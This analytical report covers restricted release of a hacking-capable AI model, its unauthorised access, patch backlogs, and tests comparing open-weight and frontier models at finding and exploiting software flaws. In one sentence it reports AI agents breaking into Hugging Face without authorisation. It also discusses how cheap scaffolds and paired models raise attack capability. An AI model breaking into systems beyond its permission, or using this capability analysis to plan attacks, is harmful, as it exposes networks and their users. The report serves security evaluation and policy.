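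The ranges leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. Nobody is defending the network, it lacks common security tools, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. In a real company, an early alert might end the attack. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had gained access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

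The tests probably understate the danger in one respect. The institute limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, but the model was still improving as it approached that limit, and a well-funded attacker could use more.

### How a restricted model can still cause harm

People with access can misuse a restricted model, outsiders can gain access to it or steal it, and someone can release an equally capable model. (Models can also do harm without an attacker, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.) The evidence for these possibilities varies a great deal.

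#### Misuse by an approved user

There appears to be no public report of an approved user attacking anyone with Mythos Preview. But David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

Small individual risks add up quickly at that scale. Suppose each person independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing the model or letting someone else in. The chance that at least one of them does is 18% with 200 people and 86% with 2,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and colleagues who share an employer's security controls are not really independent, but the example shows why expanding the programme increases the risk.

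Monitoring may not catch a dishonest employee, since criminal requests can look like ordinary security work. Uren argues that only additional context can distinguish the two, and vetting supplies some of it. But a dishonest employee has already passed the vetting, and may be using a model with fewer filters than the public gets. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to eventually need the most advanced tools, so this risk is likely to grow.

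#### Unauthorised access

A handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (April 21, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity purposes, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report two weeks later.

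Anthropic said it was investigating possible unauthorized access through a supplier's systems. The company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

No known harm followed, but that seems to be because of who got in. Criminals could have done a lot of harm in two weeks. The episode also qualifies the claim that a developer can monitor and remove the users of a restricted model. Anthropic could cut the group off, which would have been impossible with an open-weight model, but only after it discovered the group.

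#### Theft of the weights

The group that got access used the model through a supplier's systems. Copying the weights would be a different and probably much harder job, and there is no public evidence that anyone has done it. Lindner told Fortune that if a random online group could get access, China must already have breached the model, but that is speculation and doesn't follow from the incident.

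Theft of Mythos Preview's weights would be worse than unauthorised access because Anthropic could not reverse it. The thief could use the model as if it were open-weight. It might not spread further, since a government that stole it would have good reasons to keep it to itself, and running it would take a lot of hardware. The theft would probably result in a small number of very capable attackers who might be hard to notice.

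#### Successors and equals

Restricting one model does not stop other companies from building equally capable ones, and they soon caught up with the early version of Mythos Preview. In May, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview's first result. The Decoder reasonably summed this up in its headline, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Sceptics then argued that Anthropic had been exaggerating the danger, since GPT-5.5 was as capable and its launch had caused no catastrophe.

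The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch is weak evidence of what would have happened if everyone had had the version of Claude Mythos Preview that Glasswing participants used. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 was level with the early version of Mythos Preview but well behind the one participants used. It put GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead of trend.

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for a general release at the Mythos level. On June 9, it released a successor to Mythos Preview, to the public as Fable 5 and, with fewer safeguards, to selected users as Mythos 5. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards in that week, or it may have decided to release the model with imperfect ones. The US government was evidently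 not reassured, because it forced both models offline three days after the release.

Only nine weeks passed between the restricted release of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5, which was built on a stronger model. If Fable 5's safeguards worked, the public did not get that model's full hacking ability. But from then on, protection depended on the safeguards as well as on limiting who had access.

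### What the partners found and how much they fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 22, 2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

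Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed. Its figures for open-source software, which it scans separately, are more detailed. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) published newer ones in November. These figures cover vulnerabilities found by all Claude models.

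| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog roughly tripled. The true backlog may be smaller. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, and it warns that these may include false alarms. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them. On the other hand, users may not have installed the patches that exist.

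Open-source projects have too few people to fix the flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code seem to do better. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a commercial product, used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Glasswing's corporate partners have probably fixed a larger share of their flaws than open-source projects have, though that is a guess.

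Garrity (2026), who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, is more critical in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. He calculated in September that fewer than 1% of Anthropic's open-source findings had been fixed. This is too harsh, because he divided by all the "candidates", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it.

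Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. If the partners relied on similar ratings, the figure of 10,000 serious flaws is too high. Garrity also found that Anthropic's headline count included 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed.

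#### Who was left out

The first group consisted mainly of large technology companies. IAPS noted that it did not appear to include Siemens, Rockwell or Schneider Electric, which make the equipment that controls power grids, water treatment plants and factories. Anthropic acknowledged in June that power, water and healthcare had been poorly represented at first, and the expansion added organisations from all three. Many of the newcomers were suppliers whose software other organisations depend on, so the gap may have partly closed.

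Anthropic scanned open-source code for flaws, and some maintainers could apply for access, but finding the flaws did not give maintainers more time to fix them. IAPS also doubted that independent researchers would spend thousands of dollars running a model to help projects that pay little or nothing for reports.

Most organisations were never going to be Glasswing partners. A hospital, for example, relies on suppliers for its operating system, so it benefits from Glasswing only if its suppliers fix their products and it installs the updates. Some older industrial systems no longer receive updates, so finding more flaws in them does not lead to repairs.

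### Whether a head start is worth having

Anthropic's main argument for restriction is that it gives defenders a head start, a period in which they can use a capability before attackers can freely obtain it. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, an independent software developer, accepted the argument on the day of the announcement. It goes like this:

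1. Attackers will eventually get a model as good as Mythos Preview.
2. Until they do, defenders can use the model to find flaws that attackers would otherwise find later.
3. Once a flaw is repaired on every machine, a better model no longer helps anyone exploit it.
4. A restriction therefore prevents some harm even if it ends.

The second step requires attackers and defenders to find many of the same flaws. Some evidence suggests that they would. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it, so other people were already finding the same flaws.

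The third step is the weakest. A flaw stops being dangerous only if defenders find it, patch it and install the patch before the head start ends. To use invented numbers, if they find 60% of the flaws that attackers would use, patch half of those, and install half of the patches in time, they remove 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%, of the danger. Finding 90% of the flaws would raise this only to 22.5%. Still finding 60%, but patching 80% of those and installing 80% of the patches in time, would raise it to about 38%. Glasswing's results suggest that finding flaws was easier than patching them and installing the patches, so a better model alone reduces the danger by less than the number of flaws it finds would suggest.

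Patches also create a risk because they show attackers where the flaw was, as *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes. The paper adds that much of the real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public. In the same work, Anthropic found that its public models, with their safeguards switched off, could also build exploits for such flaws, though fewer than Mythos Preview. Attackers can therefore benefit from Mythos Preview's discoveries without having an equally capable model.

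The number of patches to install has also risen sharply. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations published 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May, though it cautions that easier discovery may not explain the whole increase. People whose browsers update automatically benefit from the fixes almost immediately, but a water company that updates its control systems once a year may be worse off for a while, because attackers now know about flaws that might have stayed hidden for years.

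Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run. They compare the new models to fuzzers, which people once feared would mainly help attackers but which are now a standard part of defence. But they warn that the transition may be "tumultuous", and that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly. Giving defenders a head start is meant to help during this period.

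#### Uren's objection

Uren thinks the effort is misplaced. He argued that by June 2026 open-weight models had come close enough to the frontier that the dangerous capabilities could not be kept from criminals. He said governments should prepare for everyone to have a model at the level of Mythos 5 on their desk. Ordinary hacking no longer required a frontier model.

Uren is right about ordinary hacking, but his evidence did not show that attackers already had an equivalent of Mythos Preview. His main example was Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model that an independent evaluation found competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws, the skills that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Opus 4.5 was also older than Opus 4.6, which produced two Firefox exploits compared with Mythos Preview's 181. Uren also conceded that open-weight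 models could not yet run fully automated campaigns and mainly helped expert users.

Uren's objection is stronger as a prediction. IAPS expected Chinese models to reach the level of Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner. Anthropic said in June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was soon a test of how much of that time defenders would get. If the restriction was going to fail within a year anyway, Uren can fairly ask whether it deserves so much attention.

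But even a temporary delay can be useful. Uren calls the security improvements he wants a "heavy lift", and a few extra months would help with them. He uses similar reasoning in the same column to defend police operations against criminal networks. Several networks were back within three to six months, but he argues that the disruptions had lasting effects and that the police have to keep going.

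Unlike a police takedown, which hinders criminals without harming their victims, restricting a model also keeps it from defenders outside the programme. A restriction is therefore easier to justify when the organisations in the programme make the software that everyone else uses, and when they can get fixes to those users before the delay ends.

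## Small open-weight models tried on bugs that Mythos found

A head start helps defenders less if attackers can already find the same flaws with downloadable models. The security company AISLE made roughly this argument within two days of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview. Sceptics widely cited its experiment, often to support claims it had not tested.

### What AISLE tested

Stanislav Fort founded AISLE, which sells a system that uses AI models to find and repair software flaws. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes an experiment on two flaws that Anthropic had publicised. The first, listed in a public catalogue as CVE-2026-4747, had sat for 17 years in the network file-sharing code of the FreeBSD operating system. Mythos Preview had found and exploited it by itself. The second was the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

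AISLE gave each model only the function (a short, self-contained piece of code) that contained the flaw, rather than asking it to search FreeBSD or OpenBSD. Its researchers also explained what the FreeBSD function did and which value in it came from the network, and for OpenBSD they hinted at the kind of behaviour to look into. Each model answered in a single call, without using tools or running any code.

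| Model | Recognised the FreeBSD flaw | Called the repaired FreeBSD code safe | AISLE's grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 3 of 3 runs | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | 0 of 3 | A− |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | no result | C+ |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | Yes | 1 of 3 | D |
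| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 2 of 3 | F |

All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw and rated it as serious. Six of them are open-weight, all except Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Codestral 2508. The smallest, gpt-oss-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens. DeepSeek R1 is much larger, with 671 billion parameters, and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

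The OpenBSD flaw depends on a subtle point of arithmetic, and only gpt-oss-120b explained it fully. Kimi K2 explained part of it, while Qwen3 32B described the code as robust.

The table includes a column on repaired code because a reader, Chase Brower, gave gpt-oss-20b the FreeBSD function after the fix and the model still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then repeated the test with seven of the models, which raised 13 false alarms in 19 runs on the repaired code. A model that calls nearly everything vulnerable will also flag real flaws, so detection by eight out of eight models is much weaker evidence than it sounds. Only gpt-oss-120b judged both the vulnerable and repaired versions correctly every time.

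But gpt-oss-120b failed a third test, on simple, harmless code that looks dangerous. The smaller gpt-oss-20b passed, as did DeepSeek R1 and Claude Opus 4.6, while most of the older Anthropic models failed. Fort concludes that hacking ability is "jagged", meaning that no model is best at every task and a larger model may do worse than a smaller one. The experiment supports this better than any claim about Mythos Preview, which AISLE couldn't test.

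### Recognising a flaw and finding one

To use an unknown flaw, someone has to decide where to look, recognise that something is wrong, confirm that the problem is real, and build an exploit. AISLE's first experiment tested whether models could recognise that something was wrong, and touched on building an exploit. Fort says the results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

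Choosing where to look is hard because the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. AISLE had already done most of the search by giving the models the right function.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much that help mattered. Semgrep, which sells tools that scan code for flaws, gave five models eight attempts at each of the same two flaws. Three of the models were closed (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and Semgrep classed the other two as open-source (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus). When the models received the whole file, they named the right function as the main problem in only 3 of 80 attempts.

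The models did much better when given only the function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 worked out an important part of the FreeBSD flaw in all eight attempts, and Qwen 3.6-plus did so in six. DeepSeek R1 did worse, though Semgrep's text and tables are inconsistent about how much worse. DeepSeek once described the OpenBSD flaw correctly but then concluded that the code was safe.

Even Semgrep's harder test, which gave the models a whole file, left out most of the search because the researchers knew which file to open.

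*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone companies pay to try to break into their systems), points out that the FreeBSD flaw is a textbook case of a kind that models have probably seen many times in training. Anthropic had also called it relatively straightforward. All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw but only one fully explained the harder one, so the headline result may not extend to the flaws attackers would find most valuable, which other people have missed for years.

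AISLE also asked the models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They reasoned sensibly, but none proposed the method Mythos Preview had used to get round the main obstacle. Several suggested alternatives, which AISLE did not test. The gap between models seems wider for exploitation. The same essay cites ExploitBench, a test of exploits against the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. Mythos took over the system on 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5.

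### The cost of false alarms

Real flaws are rare, so even a fairly accurate model will raise mostly false alarms when it searches a large program. Suppose one function in 10,000 contains a serious flaw, and a model catches 90% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound functions. These figures are invented, but they are more favorable to the model than most of AISLE's results on repaired code.

The model has a 90% chance of catching the one flaw in 10,000 functions. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,999 sound functions, or about 500. On average, it raises about 555 false alarms (500 ÷ 0.9) for each flaw it finds.

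In general, if *b* is the share of functions with a flaw, *s* the share of flaws that the model catches and *f* the share of sound functions that it wrongly flags, the model raises *f*(1 − *b*) ÷ *sb* false alarms for each flaw it catches. Catching every flaw instead of 90% would reduce this number only from 555 to 500, while wrongly flagging 0.5% of sound functions instead of 5% would reduce it to about 56. When a model searches a large code base, avoiding false alarms therefore matters more than catching slightly more flaws. AISLE's first result measured only how well models catch flaws.

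A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If it also passes 90% of real flaws and 5% of false ones, about 31 false alarms remain for each true find. But asking the same model again may not provide an independent check. Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-20b were each wrong about the repaired FreeBSD code in all three runs. It is safer to use a different model, or to run the program and see whether it fails.

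False alarms burden defenders more than attackers. Each one takes a volunteer maintainer's time away from real repairs, and Fort blames such noise for the end of curl's bug bounty programme. An attacker can ignore most of a model's reports and stop at the first flaw that works, but still needs either the skill to tell which flaws are real or a model that can confirm them by building exploits. A cheap model that only recognises flaws is therefore probably much more useful to an expert than to a beginner.

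In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier applies the same standard to Anthropic, arguing that nobody can tell whether the showcased finds are representative without knowing the false-alarm rate in Mythos's unfiltered output. The penetration tester's essay notes that Schneier apparently advises AISLE, but his point is fair regardless.

### Whether the system matters more than the model

Fort says the software around the model should catch the false alarms. This software, often called a scaffold or harness, chooses the code that the model sees, gives it tools and checks its answers. He argues that competitors can't easily copy this system and the expertise built into it. AISLE sells such a system and so has an interest in this argument, while Anthropic sells the model and has the opposite interest.

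In a second AISLE post, *System Over Model*, Fort described testing the idea with nano-analyzer, a simple program that goes through a code base one file at a time. A model first writes a short briefing on the file, then looks for flaws, and then reviews each suspected flaw in several rounds. When AISLE ran it on the whole 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw, gpt-oss-120b found the flaw in three of three runs, gpt-oss-20b in two and Qwen3 32B in one. On the repaired file, these models raised only one false alarm about that flaw in nine runs, though AISLE did not count false alarms about other code in the file.

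Both companies tested GPT-5.4 on this file, which allows a rough comparison. The model found the flaw in all three runs with AISLE's program, but with Semgrep's plain prompt it named the right function as the main problem in only two of eight attempts. The scoring rules differed and the samples are tiny, but the results suggest that AISLE's program made a large difference. AISLE already knew about this flaw when it built the program, an advantage that a real search would lack.

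AISLE then used GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model, to scan the whole FreeBSD kernel. Hundreds of suspected flaws survived the automatic review, and the researchers examined the 30 to 40 that ranked highest, with help from coding assistants. Several were real. FreeBSD's maintainer for the file-sharing code confirmed one, and the security team was investigating another that seemed to be about 26 years old. AISLE's experiments that weekend cost less than $100 in total model fees. This is the best evidence in either post that a cheap model can find unknown flaws without being told where to look. But that model was closed, and open-weight models recognised the 26-year-old flaw only afterwards, when AISLE gave them the file. The program also detected only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found earlier with its full system.

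Other attempts to repeat the work had mixed results. *System Over Model, Tested*, by clearbluejar, ran nano-analyzer on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run cast doubt on that result. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* tested two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, using a workflow that split the code into chunks. Both found the FreeBSD flaw every time, but only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD one, and neither got more than partial results on two other flaws that Mythos had found.

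*Beyond Fable*, by the security consultancy SRLabs, reports that a small open-weight model on a laptop, given the right scaffold, produced about as many findings as Opus 4.6 on two applications. The number of findings alone is weak evidence of how well a model finds real bugs, because false alarms also raise the count.

#### Semgrep's test of GLM-5.2

Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) compared models and systems on a different kind of flaw. Some websites identify each customer's record by a number but don't check whether the person requesting it is allowed to see it, so a user can read another person's record by changing the number. The flaw is hard to spot because it is a missing check, and no step in the code looks obviously dangerous.

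Semgrep scored each setup by F1, which falls when a model misses real flaws or raises false alarms. F1 equals 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of reported flaws that are real and *R* is the share of real flaws that the model reports.

| Setup | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Semgrep's own system | 61% |
| Opus 4.8 in Semgrep's own system | 53% |
| GLM-5.2, prompt only | 39% |
| Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 37% |
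| Opus 4.8/4.7 in Claude Code | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding tool | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4, prompt only | 17% |

GPT-5.5 scored three times as high in Semgrep's system as in OpenAI's general coding tool, which supports Fort's claim. Semgrep's system pointed the model to the parts of each application that handled requests, so here again the system had done some of the searching. The choice of model also mattered, since GLM-5.2 scored more than twice as high as DeepSeek V4 with the same simple setup and prompt. Semgrep did not run GLM-5.2 in its own system, so it is unclear whether the gains from the system and the model would add up.

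Semgrep cautioned that this was one task, one dataset and one run, and a new round in August proved the warning justified. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 26.8% in that round, while Mythos scored about 23.7% and found only 20 of 144 real flaws. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's own security product, which was looking for many kinds of flaw at once, and scored it by a different method, so these results don't show that GLM-5.2 is the better hacker. The same post found that the share of flaws GPT-5.6 Sol caught varied 6.5-fold among three harnesses.

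Semgrep also has a product to sell, and its own system came first in its June table. In August it left that system out of the main tables and acknowledged its commercial interest.

Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* reported a finding that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 could match Mythos at finding bugs "with additional prompting", which may have involved a lot of human help. The blogger thezvi replied in *WSJ Article Claiming China Has Matched Anthropic Is Obvious Nonsense* that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos only in the easy scenarios. CAISI (2026), the US government centre that tests AI models, ran a broader assessment and put GLM-5.2's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6.

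If Fort is even partly right, restricting a model protects less than its test scores suggest, because a better system around a weaker model can make up for some of the difference. AISLE has published nano-analyzer, so attackers can download it too.

### Two open models together

Most tests run one model at a time, but an attacker can use several. Lebovic (2026) tried using several in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, a post that promotes no product. He used his own set of ten scenarios, in which a model had to find and exploit a flaw in a target such as an online shop or a bank.

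DeepSeek v4 Pro was weaker than GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, but succeeded in different scenarios. Lebovic took the better result in each scenario and found that the pair matched Opus 4.7. For example, if two models each solved five of ten scenarios, with three in common, the pair would solve seven.

Choosing the better result afterwards is reasonable for exploits because an attacker can see which attempt got in, whereas someone with two conflicting reports about a suspected flaw can't tell which is right. On a live network, though, the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

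The pair could also use twice as many tokens as Opus 4.7. Some of the gain might have come just from trying again, and a second run of GLM-5.1 or Opus 4.7 would have shown how much. Lebovic replies that cost is usually the real limit. A full run of DeepSeek v4 Pro cost $3.57, compared with $129.24 for Opus 4.7, but he does not give the cost of the GLM-5.1 run.

The cheaper DeepSeek v4 Flash did not complete an exploit in any scenario. The small models in AISLE's experiment could recognise a flaw in code someone had selected for them, but completing an attack seems to require much more.

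### Lambert's case against alarm

In the week of the Mythos announcement, Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects that people were drawing too broad a conclusion about open-weight models. He pointed out that similar fears about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 had passed. He declares no commercial interest in the essay, though he openly wants the US to keep building the best open models.

Lambert expects open-weight models to fall further behind overall, particularly as agents that must handle varied situations. But he thinks they can stay fairly close to the frontier in coding, because developers can train on so much public code. He guesses that most of Mythos's hacking ability comes from being extremely good at coding, though he says he doesn't know how much expert knowledge went into its training. Anthropic's statement that it did not specifically train the model to hack supports his guess.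 If he is right, open-weight models should quickly get better at finding flaws in code but take longer to become capable of running a long attack against an unfamiliar network.

Lambert's main argument is that an attacker needs not only a model's weights but also a harness with tools the model knows how to use, and enough computing power to run the model. Anthropic has not published Mythos's harness, which Lambert thinks probably contains its own innovations. To estimate what Mythos would cost to run, he assumes it has about 8 trillion parameters, compared with around 1 trillion for the largest open-weight models at the time.

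These barriers are real for a model as large as Mythos, but lower for work that smaller models can do. Nano-analyzer is a single free file of about 1,700 lines. Attackers also don't need their own hardware, because companies rent out access to open-weight models. Semgrep's August run of GLM-5.2 through one such company, Fireworks, cost $4.29. Attackers who rent give up some of the secrecy that worried Saxe, because the host may keep logs.

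Skill is a further barrier. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Jason Baker of the security consultancy GuidePoint said that many of the AI-made exploits researchers had seen in real use weren't very good, and that attackers did not yet have the skill to match their ambitions. Others in the article were more worried. Travis Lanham of Armadin thought GLM-5.2 could help intruders adapt an attack once they were inside a network, and Roye Bass of Halcyon said criminals who used to buy malicious chatbots could now build their own. All three work for companies that sell security, so Baker's remark deserves some extra weight because it goes against his employer's interest.

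Lambert accepts that hacking may turn out to be the ability that makes it "morally grey" to openly release a text model above a certain level. In April, he was unsure how much of the most important software people could repair during months of private access to Mythos, and how much would never get fixed.

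## Tests of how far open-weight models trail the frontier

How soon an open-weight model catches up with Mythos Preview partly determines how much software people can repair before attackers get a model like it. AISI in the UK and CAISI in the US have studied this by giving open-weight and closed models the same hacking tests. They often express the result as a lag, the time between the release of a closed model and that of an open-weight model that performs as well. Most of their estimates for 2026 fall between four and seven months, but the estimates depend heavily on the choice of test.

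### How to calculate a lag

To measure the lag, an evaluator gives the same test to an open-weight model and to several closed models that led the field when they came out. The evaluator then finds the closed model with the most similar result and counts the months between the two releases. For example, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, so the lag was about four months. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *Import AI 465*, puts the lag at 4.3 months.

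The estimated lag depends much more on which closed model an evaluator uses for comparison than on exact release dates. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives June 16 as the model's release date, while other accounts give June 13, a difference that hardly matters. AISI judged DeepSeek V4-Pro comparable to Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. But Clark places V4-Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out three months before Opus 4.5. An evaluator who matched V4-Pro with GPT-5 would report a lag of eight months from the same results. Leading closed models come out only every few months, so a small difference in score can change the lag by the whole interval between two releases.

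The same lag in months can also represent very different amounts of progress. Suppose closed models gain 20 points a month on some scale and open-weight models trail by eight months, a gap of 160 points. If closed models then start to gain 50 points a month while the lag falls to five months, the gap grows to 250 points. A defender with the best closed model now has a bigger advantage than before, even though the lag has shrunk. Something like this may have happened in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

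### AISI's July study

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw or attacking a website. AISI chose 70 of its 96 tasks to allow comparison with older results. Of these, 18 suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

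The second kind was the cyber range, mainly "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
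| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" | None: worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 kept up with the February models at all four levels of difficulty. The top level has only eight tasks, though, so similar scores there are weak evidence of similar skill. To check whether the token limit had distorted the comparison, AISI also ran all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task. The open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

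On the range, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from the step counts whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or failed to keep track of a long plan. The difference matters because a human attacker could do the planning for a model that hacks well, but a beginner couldn't supply missing hacking skill.

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges. AISI's summary puts both models four to seven months behind the frontier, but DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the range than that suggests. It performed worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not one of the leading hacking models.

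The lag was longer for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, at six to ten months in unpublished internal tests by AISI. The lags of four and five months on the short tasks are both below that range, so the lag on those tasks has probably narrowed, but the evidence for long attacks is limited.

Clark links the longer lag on the range to a common industry view that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well. His company sells closed models, so he has an interest in this view. But Lambert, who wants open models to succeed, expected a similar pattern.

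Other tests show shorter lags. Dualuse's *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that GLM-5.1 outperformed Opus 4.6 in a private test of ten scenarios. GLM-5.1 came out before GLM-5.2, so by this test an open-weight model overtook Opus 4.6 in less than four months. Ten scenarios are too few to overturn AISI's result, but an attacker using an open-weight model may not be behind at all if their targets resemble those scenarios.

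### What the runs cost

AISI also compared costs, using the prices that developers advertise.

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| One range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

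The figures for short tasks cover only tasks that both models solved every time. This keeps failed attempts from confusing the comparison, but it leaves out the hard tasks, where a cheap model may fail repeatedly. If a run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker pays *c* ÷ *p* per success on average. A $46 run that succeeds once in ten attempts costs $460 per success, while an $85 run that succeeds six times in ten costs about $142.

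TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that in 2025 GPT-5-mini, a small closed model, matched or beat DeepSeek V3.1 at about 35% lower cost once CAISI counted retries and tool use. AISI's 2026 price comparison included only Anthropic's Opus models, so a cheaper closed model might have narrowed the price difference.

A difference of $40 will not stop a criminal who hopes for a large ransom. Cost matters more to someone who attacks many targets and expects most attempts to fail. Spending 100 million tokens on each of 1,000 networks would cost about $85,000 with Opus 4.5 and $1,190 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 would have a lower computing cost per successful attack only if it succeeded more than 71 times as often. It may well do so against difficult targets, but probably not against very easy ones.

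AISI did not run the open-weight models through their own developers' services, so what it really paid may differ from these prices.

### CAISI's single score

CAISI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In CAISI's version, model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the model's chance of solving the task is

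*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability, θ*ᵢ*, equals the task's difficulty, δ*ⱼ*. The odds of success, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), equal *e*^(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), so a fixed increase in ability always multiplies the odds by the same amount. CAISI scales its charts so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten.

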